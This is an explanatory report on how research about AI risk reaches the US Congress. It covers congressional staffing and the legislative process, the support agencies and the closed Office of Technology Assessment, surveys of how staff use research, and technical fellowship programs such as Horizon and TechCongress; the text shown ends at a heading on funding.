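# How research on AI risk reaches the US Congress, and what changes legislators' decisions

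## How Congress makes decisions and who gives it technical advice

The United States Congress writes federal law through two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100. Both must pass a bill in identical words before it goes to the president. A growing number of bills concern artificial intelligence, and some address AI risk, meaning severe harm from advanced AI, mainly catastrophic misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. Few members trained as scientists or engineers. They learn about the research through aides, fellows on short placements, meetings with outside groups, written briefs and hearings.

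The aides often lack knowledge about AI too. Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he says aides come to him with "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further instructions.

### Offices, committees and leaders

Each member of Congress has a personal office whose staff cover every subject Congress deals with. By law, a House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the home district and help constituents with problems. The chief of staff runs the office, hires staff, and protects the member's time and political standing. The legislative director manages the policy staff and is usually the last to review a vote recommendation before it reaches the member. A few legislative assistants work under the director and divide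 the subjects among themselves. The assistant who covers AI may also cover telecommunications and veterans' affairs, and is the one who takes the meetings, reads or skims the briefs, and writes the memo. Many offices also host a fellow, who serves for a limited term, is usually paid by an outside organization, and does much the same work as a legislative assistant on fewer subjects.

Committees have deeper knowledge of their subjects. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, each committee has authority over certain subjects and has staff from both parties. The majority's staff answer to the chair, and the minority's staff answer to the ranking member, who is the minority's senior member on the committee. Committee staff prepare the hearings and do much of the drafting. In a talk to public affairs professionals, consultant Mike Ricci (2026) called committee chairs "jurisdictional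 gatekeepers" and described their staff as the key experts on a subject.

Party leaders decide what gets a vote. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader control the schedule, and the whip counts votes. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. Leaders can also create new forums. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan AI task force, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its co-chair. Members who want a law still have to ask the leaders to act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) covers a September letter in which representatives of both parties urged the leadership to respond to "warning shots" before a true catastrophe.

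On October 20, 2026, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that he was hiring an AI policy fellow for a paid position in his Washington office. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that no other House member appears to have directly recruited someone to personal staff to work only on AI. Moran told Irwin that in every other office, the person assigned to AI also covers several other subjects. His fellow will serve in the Congress that begins in January 2027, alongside the legislative aide who already covers AI.

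Moran had already introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, which would make frontier AI companies, those building the most capable models, report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require them to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. But he does not sit on a committee with the right staff. Irwin explains that committee staff usually prepare technical briefings for the committee's members, and personal staff then interpret these and fit them to their own member's priorities. Moran sits on Ways and Means, which handles taxes, on Ethics, and on a select committee on China that has technology specialists but no power to amend a bill or send it to the floor, so he is hiring his own expert. Committee expertise is also not very stable, because the majority party hires most of the specialists and a change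 of majority changes who picks them.

### From idea to floor vote

When a bill is still an idea, nearly everything about it is undecided, including whether the problem warrants a law. The idea may come from a member of Congress, an aide, a constituent or an advocacy group that has already drafted language. Staff write an outline, and lawyers in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel turn it into statutory text.

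Technical advice is probably most useful during drafting. A bill like Moran's has to settle which companies count as frontier developers, what a dangerous capability is and how long a company has to report one. Someone who has worked with frontier systems can spot a definition that wouldn't cover what it was meant to. Sponsors sometimes publish a draft before they introduce the bill, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did in June 2026 with the nearly 270-page Great American AI Act. This let outsiders argue over the wording while it was still easy to change.

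Next the sponsor's staff look for cosponsors, legislators who publicly sign another member's bill. Before the bill is introduced, a colleague whose name the sponsor badly wants can ask for changes in exchange for signing. After that, the text doesn't change until a committee takes it up, and new information can affect only whether a member signs. Political scientists like to count cosponsorships because they are public and dated. But cosponsoring requires little commitment, since a member can sign a bill while expecting never to vote on it.

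When a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to a committee, and most bills go no further. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022), a tracking page for one such bill, shows a typical history. The sponsor introduced the bill on February 2, 2022, it went to the Committee on House Administration the same day, and it died there. Committees have time for only a small fraction of the bills they receive. The House numbers its bills in order, and by late October 2026 the count for the current two-year Congress had nearly reached 11,000.

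If the chair decides to act, the committee usually holds a hearing first. The chair picks the topic and most of the witnesses, and committee staff write the background memo and many of the questions. The hearing puts claims on the record and gives staff an idea of which provisions members will dispute, but it doesn't change the bill's text. Committee members do that at the markup, where they propose amendments and vote on them. The chair often opens the markup with a complete substitute that staff have negotiated over the preceding weeks, so an expert who calls that morning is generally too late.

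*Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* draws on interviews about health policy with 24 legislators, aides, legislative researchers and outside experts. The interviewees thought that nonpartisan research mattered mainly in the policy committees and that legislators used it too little in the process as a whole. The study was small and did not cover Congress, but the reason seems general: policy committees are where people whose job is to know the subject examine bills.

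Members have even less room to change a bill once it reaches the floor. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and senators tend to bargain over large provisions. Information at this stage mostly affects how members vote. The big exception is legislation that Congress must pass every year, above all the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and often includes smaller bills. Irwin mentions three export control bills, all cosponsored by Moran, that could pass this way. The decisive moment for such a bill is when a few committee and leadership staff settle the final package, and the bill may never have had its own hearing.

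### The support agencies

Members and aides can also turn to the support agencies, nonpartisan bodies inside the legislative branch that do research for Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions and writes reports. The National Academies, nonprofit scientific bodies outside the legislative branch, write long studies at the government's request. Congress also gets technical advice from think tanks, universities, executive agencies and lobbyists, according to the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard. Committees have 33 percent fewer staff than in 1994, and the support agencies 39 percent fewer, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*.

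The Congressional Research Service (CRS) began in 1914 as a reference desk. A 1970 law turned it into a policy research service, with specialists who could judge whether a proposal was advisable and project its results. In fiscal year 2024, CRS gave congressional offices 75,000 custom responses, held 1,850 in-person consultations and published about 1,000 new reports, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. Staff who want help with AI can request consultations or research from CRS, according to its guide for aides, *Policy and Legislative Research for Congressional Staff*.

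CRS may not give the aide a judgment. In the mid-1990s the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich cut the staff of CRS and GAO by more than a fifth, and CRS managers became wary of offending anyone. A 2004 memorandum required analysts to take a position of "neutrality" when they spoke in public. In 2012 CRS withdrew an analyst's report on tax policy after some members objected to its conclusions, then reissued it with softer language but the same conclusions. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, recalls that for a time managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". This neutrality is awkward for a subject like AI risk, because an aide who reads that experts disagree about loss of control will want to know whose arguments are better, and a neutral summary gives him little help in deciding.

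### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than two decades Congress also had an agency that worked only on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts that members complained in the 1960s that the president had the whole scientific community to advise him while they had nobody. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often took their expert advice from the scientists who would spend the money if a program went through. Today a common complaint about AI briefings is the same, but with companies in place of scientists. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created OTA to give Congress early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies.

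Congress designed the Office of Technology Assessment so that neither party could control it. Its governing board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber, split equally between the parties, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years. A committee chair could request a study for themselves, the ranking minority member, or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. An advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of GAO and CRS could review the office's work when the board asked. The office's reports laid out the issues for Congress but did not recommend a policy.

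The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings. For most of its existence, the law capped its permanent staff at 143 or fewer, and the office relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge. Its budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million a year at the end ($21.3 million after a late cut). Transformer estimates that this is about $45 million in today's money.

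Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, as part of Gingrich's drive to shrink the government. Critics mainly argued that GAO, CRS, the National Academies or the universities could do the same work, although a House subcommittee had concluded in 1978 that no other legislative body could do OTA's job. Critics also called its reports slow, costly and sometimes biased, and said that it served a narrow group of members. The complaint about slowness is the hardest to dismiss, because an assessment that comes out after a bill's markup is of little use to the people who requested it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so the office still legally exists, and Congress would only need to appropriate money and fill the board and the council again to reopen it.

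GAO took over part of OTA's work. In 2002 Congress began directing it to do technology assessments, and it had finished 16 by 2019. OTA had put out more than 30 publications a year, many of them short. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and a plan to reach 140. It now has more than 100. Kosar, now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

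### The argument over rebuilding it

Those who want the office back say that the existing agencies leave gaps. Congress commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration, which reported in 2019. In testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee, Takano (2024) listed the gaps the study found: help in reaching outside experts, consultation, short-to-medium-term reports, and scanning for distant developments. The study recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and adding a small advisory office. Congress has strengthened the two agencies but has not added the office. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that GAO, CRS and the National Academies never had the autonomy and internal culture that made OTA useful. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) presents a plan for a modern successor to OTA.

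Max Moran (2026), a namesake of the congressman, complains in the opinion piece *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that OTA once gave lawmakers a good source of information other than the industry. He adds that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

One argument against reviving OTA is that it would duplicate GAO's work. This argument is stronger now than it was in 1995, because GAO has its own team, which has doubled in size. The 2019 study did not evaluate bringing OTA back, on the ground that Congress had spent years building the same capacity at GAO. Another argument is cost. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has argued for a revival, thinks an equivalent office would cost closer to $100 million a year today. The House voted $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final law left it out. The latest request is still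 for $6 million, which would fund roughly an eighth of what Congress closed. Kosar adds that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

The latest attempt to reopen OTA came at the end of October 2026. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes H.R. 10946, a bill by Rep. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, with Obernolte, a Republican, and three other Democrats. The bill would reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology, require it to answer questions within two weeks, and coordinate its work with GAO and CRS to avoid overlap. The staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. It will lapse, as the earlier versions did, unless both chambers pass it before this Congress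 ends in early January.

The drafting reflects old criticisms. The two-week deadline addresses the complaint about slowness, but nobody can write a full technology assessment in two weeks, so the new office would be closer to a help desk. The one-year placements would bring in people Congress cannot afford to hire, some of whom would presumably come from the companies whose claims the office has to check.

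Both sides argue mostly from recollection. Congress closed OTA for every committee at once, leaving no committee that still had it as a comparison, so no one knows whether legislation on technology got worse without it.

### What staff say about their sources

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, has asked senior aides about expertise several times. In the 2016 survey, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress*, 81% said that access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch was very important, and 24% were very satisfied with it. The sample was 184 people, as Roll Call's *Congress is broken and staff members know why* (2017) reported. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, brings better news: between 2022 and 2023 the share who were very satisfied rose by 20 percentage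 points. (A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10% to 15% is 5 points, or half as much again.)

That rise is weak evidence. The foundation invited about 2,700 senior staff to take part and 138 did, a response rate of 5%. It left neutral and "don't know" answers out of its percentages. It also asked about expertise in general, so an aide who was very happy with CRS's work on farm policy would count as satisfied.

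Surveys of congressional staff tend to get few responses. The newsletter First Branch Forecast notes that offices discourage staff from answering them, and hardly any researchers have observed aides at work in their offices. According to the newsletter, aides work under great time pressure and rarely start from the CRS website. Much depends on whether the aide wants an objective answer or support for an opinion already formed.

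A team at Penn State's Research-to-Policy Collaboration tried to measure legislators' use of research better with the Legislative Use of Research Survey. *Pulling back the curtain* (Long, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes its five scales, which measure how much staff report using research, how much they value it, how often they deal with researchers, how often they get information from general sources such as the internet, and how often they get it from research sources such as university experts. The survey had 68 questions and a sample of 80 congressional staff, according to Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021). Half of the people the team emailed cold (50.8%) replied, and 64% of those agreed to complete the survey, or about a third of the total. Response rates in earlier studies were 9% to 15%. The team also checked statistically that answers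 to the questions within each scale were consistent with one another. The survey is a respectable measure of what staff report about themselves, but an aide who thinks he ought to use research may well report using more of it than he does.

An aide who receives research can use it in three ways, known in the literature as substantive, conceptual and strategic use. Substantive use means using research to shape a policy the office has not yet settled. Conceptual use means using it to understand a problem, with no particular decision in view. Strategic use means using it to defend a position the office already holds.

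*Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) compared strategic with substantive use of science. Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers interviewed 42 House and Senate staff who covered energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers serving as fellows. They asked participants about the issues they worked on most and whether their office already had a position. According to Faunalytics' summary of the paper, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time, compared with 68% and 18% for the fellows. The researchers had expected more substantive use from the fellows, who had the training and a year to study the issues. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) attributes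 the result to the structure and culture of Congress. More than half of the fellows said that other considerations had outweighed the science.

William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* suggests that conceptual use may be more common than people assume, based on research into federal policymaking on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. One congressional aide told the interviewers that she looked for research mainly to bring a new perspective to her team's thinking. This and the Akerlof finding can both be true, because the obesity study classified research by what it was used for, while Akerlof and colleagues looked at whether the office had made up its mind. An aide can learn a good deal from a paper on a question the boss settled years ago. Nearly all the staff in the Akerlof study used science for background, whether or not the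 office had a position.

Congressional offices that do not yet have a position on AI risk are the most promising audience for research on it, but also the hardest to serve. When staff had to form a view from scratch, 94% named lack of time as a barrier, compared with 67% when they were backing an existing view. They also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to call. Energy and natural resources are polarized, which may have inflated the strategic share. Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* says researchers have the best openings on emerging issues that have not yet divided the parties. AI risk partly fits that description, but may not for long. Irwin reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the dangers of an industry so close to President Trump.

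How well aides know their own voters also varies with where they get their information. Leah Stokes, a political scientist, and her co-authors found that senior staff systematically misjudge what constituents want, and that staff who rely more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudge it more. This is a correlation, and staff with skewed views may simply prefer those groups. Policymakers and their staff are also getting more of their information from AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. About 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with the shares for experts and web searches.

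None of these surveys can show that information changed a decision, and according to one well-known theory, it seldom does. In 2006 the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a legislative subsidy. In their account, lobbyists mainly supply work and information to legislators who already agree with them, which helps these busy allies do more. If they are right, the members who take the most briefings on AI risk will also sponsor the most bills about it, even though the briefings didn't change anyone's mind.

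A field experiment can distinguish the two. The researcher randomly assigns real contacts, such as briefings or emails, and compares what the recipients then do with what a control group does. The control group is made up of legislators who got no contact or a different one. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in party and prior interest, so a difference too large to be luck was caused by the contact. But legislatures are small, so luck is hard to rule out. With 40 legislators in each group, for example, if 15% of the briefed legislators and 10% of the control group cosponsor a bill, that is six people against four.

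## Fellowships that place technical experts in congressional offices

Outside organizations have placed fellows in congressional offices for more than fifty years. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, sent its first seven fellows to Capitol Hill in 1973. It now places more than 250 a year across all branches of government, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. Many other groups place fellows in Congress from their own fields. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list for job seekers, includes programs in foreign relations, health and child development.

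Two younger nonprofits concentrate on technology. TechCongress places fellows only in Congress and has had nearly 140 since 2015, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose first class began in 2022, specializes in AI and biotechnology. It also places people in federal agencies and think tanks.

### From application to office

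Horizon asks applicants for written answers, then interviews them, checks their references and pays them to do a short work test. It set an August 30 deadline for its 2027 cohort and planned to send most offers by the end of November, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, which closed its 2027 applications in June, asks for a policy memo and personal essays. Neither program requires government experience.

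The programs use the word "technical" loosely. Khan recalls that in its first years TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience. It has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists, and its newer specialties include energy permitting and the delivery of government benefits. These fellows may be very useful to Congress, but an office that wants someone who knows how companies train and test frontier models has to check that its fellow does.

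Pay also affects who applies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he didn't want the salary to be a reason to turn the program down, but he also didn't want to attract people who would never accept a government salary afterward. Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 at the time, and the standard rate for 2027 is $130,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Fellow* (2026) advertises a stipend at an annual rate of $154,000.

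Horizon trains its fellows remotely and part-time for about ten weeks, so they can keep their jobs, and then brings them to Washington for a weekend. TechCongress trains its fellows in person for three weeks. According to TechCongress (2026), the 16 fellows who arrived in January spent the first week learning how Congress is structured, what each committee oversees and how a bill moves through Congress. In the second week they studied sample memos, learned how to plan a committee hearing, and toured the Congressional Research Service. Former fellows also walked them through past work on algorithmic accountability and data privacy. Nearly all of the training is about Congress because fellows are expected to know the technology already. They get little more training once they start. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft and became a fellow in 2022, says Congress has no plan for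 training new people, and that much of what they need to know spreads by word of mouth.

Fellows find a host much as they would find a job. TechCongress holds a reception on Capitol Hill in late January where fellows meet staff from interested offices, and interviews follow in February and March. Horizon's 2027 fellows will go through matching in April and May. They choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon introduces them, gives feedback on their applications and helps them practice for interviews. Most get more than one offer, and nearly all find a place.

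TechCongress had hoped to place 20 fellows in 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15, ten in personal offices and five with committees. Nine of the 15 job descriptions mention AI, often alongside energy, jobs, privacy or national security. None mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so a fellow who came to Washington to work on AI risk will probably spend much of the year on other things. Some fellows cover as many subjects as any legislative assistant. Stephen Duraiswamy, who works for Rep. Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

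### Why an outside body may pay

House rules forbid members from supplementing their official budgets with private money. In 1977 a House ethics committee extended the ban to free labor, reasoning that a donated worker is no different from a donated salary. It made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programs that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. That exception is the legal basis for fellowships in the House.

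Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), an organization with no ties to a congressional office should run the fellowship program and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. The office must not give a fellow work that would benefit the sponsor. In the manual's example, the Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while the drug company that employs her keeps paying her, provided she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

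Under the rule, a fellow is there mainly to learn, and Khan calls the TechCongress fellowship "a master's in Congress". But TechCongress's job advertisement (2026) says fellows do much the same work as other congressional staff, and offices plainly want them for that work. The manual doesn't specify how much useful work a fellow can do before the arrangement stops being mainly educational.

The Senate relies more on disclosure. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone from outside the government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the work lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must report to the ethics committee who is paying the person and how much. These reports are due at the start, at the end of each quarter, and when the person leaves.

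Many offices and fellows have ignored these requirements. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that sponsors congressional fellows itself, checked the Senate's paper files against AAAS's alumni directory. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reports that for 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, only 30% of fellows had both required forms on file. For 2017–2018 the share was 50%. About 14% of the reports filed from 2016 to 2018 left out who was paying. The House had no disclosure requirement, so nobody could run the same check there. These figures are eight years old and compliance may have improved, but Congress had no complete record of its fellows, which makes fellowships harder to study. The missing records also matter to critics of Horizon, who argue that its donors have an interest in AI policy.

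### The work

A fellow usually reports to a senior aide, such as the legislative director in a member's personal office or the staff director on a committee. The host office decides what the fellow works on. TechCongress says the job includes research, briefing members and other staff, writing legislation, preparing hearings and markups, and finding allies for a bill.

Lars Erik Schönander, a TechCongress fellow with the Senate Small Business Committee under Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, has said that most of his policy work consisted of writing, reading and rewriting legislation. He said he met fewer outside groups than he would have in a personal office, and did data analysis that nobody else was in a position to do, since the Congressional Research Service doesn't specialize in it. He used public records to trace companies with foreign ties in a federal program that funds small-business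 research. Ernst called out one of these companies at a hearing, and two months later the office published a report he had worked on.

Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020, when Democrats were in the minority. She thought a bill from the office would probably not advance, so she chose to work on oversight, meaning investigations and letters that press agencies or companies to explain their actions. She also worked on three bills, but none was introduced. She says her investigations went better, and that one, into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, led the agency to correct its estimate of the COVID death risk for people of color.

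A fellow with ten or twelve months can finish a letter because it doesn't need a committee, floor time or 60 Senate votes. Judging fellowships by the number of bills passed misses this work. It also leaves very little to count, because most bills fail no matter who drafts them.

### The main programs compared

The table shows each program's most recently advertised terms. It includes the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Samuel Hammond works, because its training is also called a fellowship, though that training is quite different from the other programs.

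| Program | Size | Length | Pay | Eligibility | Party balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 100 fellows and alumni in total | One year, renewable; six months for junior fellows | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ by level, plus benefits | Right to work in the US | Nine Republican and six Democratic offices, in one count |
| TechCongress | 16 arrived in January 2026; 15 placed | January to October, or to December for senior fellows | $78,000 annual rate; $100,600 for senior fellows | US citizens with at least two years' experience | Eight Democratic, six Republican, one unstated |
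| AAAS | Over 250 a year, in all branches | One year | Partner societies pay the fellows they sponsor | Doctorate, or an engineering master's with long experience | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 20 in summer 2026 | Eight weeks, part-time | $1,500 stipend | Conservative policy professionals | Conservatives only |

Horizon and TechCongress differ most in where they place fellows. TechCongress places all of them in Congress, while Horizon may also place them in agencies or think tanks. Horizon advertises for entry-level candidates, but its junior fellows can now go only to think tanks (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026). This restriction is recent. Charlie Mlcek, who graduated in 2025, was the first person to win Horizon's congressional fellowship straight from a bachelor's degree, and he went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Washington and Lee University's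 *W&L Outcomes*. For the 2027 cohort, applicants for congressional placements will typically need three years of relevant work or a doctorate.

TechCongress aims for an equal split between the parties and came fairly close in 2026. Horizon's placements lean Republican, according to a count in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article critical of the institute. With so few fellows, a couple of placements either way would change the balance.

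AAAS runs by far the largest program, but only some of the fellows in each class go to Congress. In 2017–2018, for example, AAAS arranged 26 Senate fellowships. Its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) describes the fellows as doctoral-level scientists and highly experienced engineers with master's degrees. More than 30 partner organizations, many of them scientific societies, choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps these fellows find an office. AAAS added a group of legislative placements devoted to AI for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). If AAAS keeps this group, it could become a major source of AI expertise for Congress.

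The Foundation for American Innovation mostly trains people who already have jobs in policy. Fellows meet weekly over lunch or dinner, go on a weekend retreat and write a short memo, and they need no technical background. The foundation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows and alumni, 15 of whom work in Congress, including the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee and two of his colleagues. Mlcek is also on the list, so the same person can count as a success for two programs. The foundation has renamed the course for its winter 2027 cohort. Its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* lists six topics, among them chips, energy and competition with China, and the only one with "safety" in its title concerns children and the family. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, runs a similar six-week course for congressional staff, described in its *Congressional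 Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*.

These courses are cheap, and they reach people who may stay in Congress for years. But two or three hours a week for eight weeks won't teach an aide to judge a company's safety tests. The sponsor also chooses the speakers. A fellow working in a congressional office costs far more and helps only that office, but can answer questions the day they come up.

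A third kind of fellowship involves no congressional work. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, brought fellows to Washington from June to August 2026. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says each fellow carried out a research project under an expert's supervision. Their papers might reach Congress later, but through the same channels as other research.

### What happens afterward

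Near the end of the term, most fellows look for a job. TechCongress pays for up to three sessions with a career coach and lets senior fellows stay an extra month, partly to help with the job search. Horizon may renew a fellow for a second term, which the fellow can use to move from a think tank to Congress.

Some offices hire their fellows full-time. TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* (2025) reports that TechCongress placed 14 fellows that year and that five of them went on to full-time jobs in Congress. Rahul Hebbar, for example, stayed at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where he now handles export controls on emerging technology. Connor Sandagata became a policy advisor on AI to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. By late 2025, 35 of the more than 130 people TechCongress had placed had become congressional staff. TechCongress says that about two-thirds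 of its alumni work in the public sector or in what it calls social impact.

More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a group that directs donors to charities, put the share at 100% when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows. These figures don't show whether Horizon keeps more people in public service than TechCongress does, because TechCongress's one in four counts only staff jobs in Congress, while "policy and government" includes think tanks, where many Horizon fellows start.

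### What named fellows worked on

Few fellows can point to a particular change they made in a bill. The closest example is Allison Jia, a computer science student whom Stanford University sent to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee for a summer. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* says she helped finish the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The committee's team consulted more than 100 companies, agencies and other groups on the text. When Jia disagreed with a definition, she researched it and presented her evidence, and the team changed the wording. The bill grew partly out of a hearing that Liana Keesing, a fellow from the year before, helped organize.

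Technical experts should be able to give this kind of help, and it is most useful at this stage. But the account of the edits is Jia's own, and her manager, the committee counsel Evie Freeman, praised the program only in general terms. The bill also concerned the government's own use of AI, which is a very different subject from catastrophic risk.

Two other fellows appear in the public record because Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska thanked them when the Senate passed a large energy bill in 2016. The American Nuclear Society was paying one, Benjamin Reinke, and a national laboratory was paying the other, Brie Van Cleve. POGO picked out both cases because the bill would probably have benefited the organizations paying them, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final version. Murkowski's thanks are good evidence that both fellows worked on the bill, but the public can't tell which sections.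 Both later took staff jobs on the energy committee.

The best-known AI case, and the least clear, is that of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office had earlier worked with Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China. His office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon says hosts direct all of its fellows' work. The fellow may have written much of the bill, or Banks, who already wanted tighter controls, might have introduced the same text anyway.

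### Why nobody knows what a fellow changes

Lin missed having numbers when she moved from engineering to policy, because without them she couldn't tell whether her work had any effect. The programs have the same problem, because they can count placements, jobs and bills but can't know what would have happened without the fellow.

Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on fellows' careers with confidence. Horizon chooses people with demonstrated expertise who want to work in government, and Zwetsloot has said that it has to select for people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run. If more than 90% of fellows then stay in policy, that is partly a result of this selection, and some would have gone to work in Washington without help. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public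 service. They may well be right, but they had won places in the program, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors.

Offices and fellows also choose each other. An office that interviews AI experts probably already plans to do something about AI, and will pick a fellow who suits its plans. Grant, for her part, chose an office that specialized in oversight. If offices with fellows introduce more AI bills than other offices, their earlier interest could explain the whole difference. Some would have found an expert without a fellowship program, as Rep. Nathaniel Moran is doing by hiring his own.

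A fellow is close to a literal case of legislative subsidy. If the fellows in Akerlof and colleagues' survey are typical, a fellow would make a committed office faster and more accurate but would seldom change its mind, which might not be the effect people hope for. The added speed and accuracy could still be very useful to an office drafting a bill on AI risk.

A better study would compare the offices that got a fellow with those that made an offer but didn't get one. The second group must exist, because most Horizon fellows receive several offers and can accept only one, and the programs know which offices are in it. Researchers could count the bills each office introduced, the letters it sent and the questions it asked at hearings before, during and after the placement. Every office in the comparison would have been interested enough to make an offer. One bias would remain, because fellows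 presumably accept the offices where they expect to get the most done. A program could remove it by asking each fellow to name two offices they would be equally happy to join, then tossing a coin to choose between them.

A natural way to measure the fellowship's effect on careers is to compare the last applicants accepted with the first rejected. Horizon's work tests and interviews would help identify both groups. If they are nearly equal in ability and motivation, a large gap in how many work in government five years later would be good evidence that the fellowship mattered.

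The main obstacle to measuring fellows' effect is how few of them there are. If 30% of offices without a fellow introduced an AI bill in a given Congress, and having a fellow raised that share to 45%, the effect would be very large. A study would still need about 160 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and TechCongress has placed fewer fellows than that since it began. Several programs would have to pool their records over a number of years. The quality of an office's work may be easier to study than the number of bills it introduces. Engineers could grade the definitions in bills and the technical questions at hearings without knowing which offices had a fellow, and each office would supply many examples.

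## Who pays for fellows, staff trips and lobbying on AI

Outside organizations pay for much of the AI expertise that reaches Congress. Charitable foundations pay fellows. Trade groups and universities pay for trips and courses, and companies pay lobbyists. Critics say this money buys laws that suit the funders. There is good evidence that money gets people meetings, but much less that it changes what legislators decide.

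### The argument over Horizon's donors

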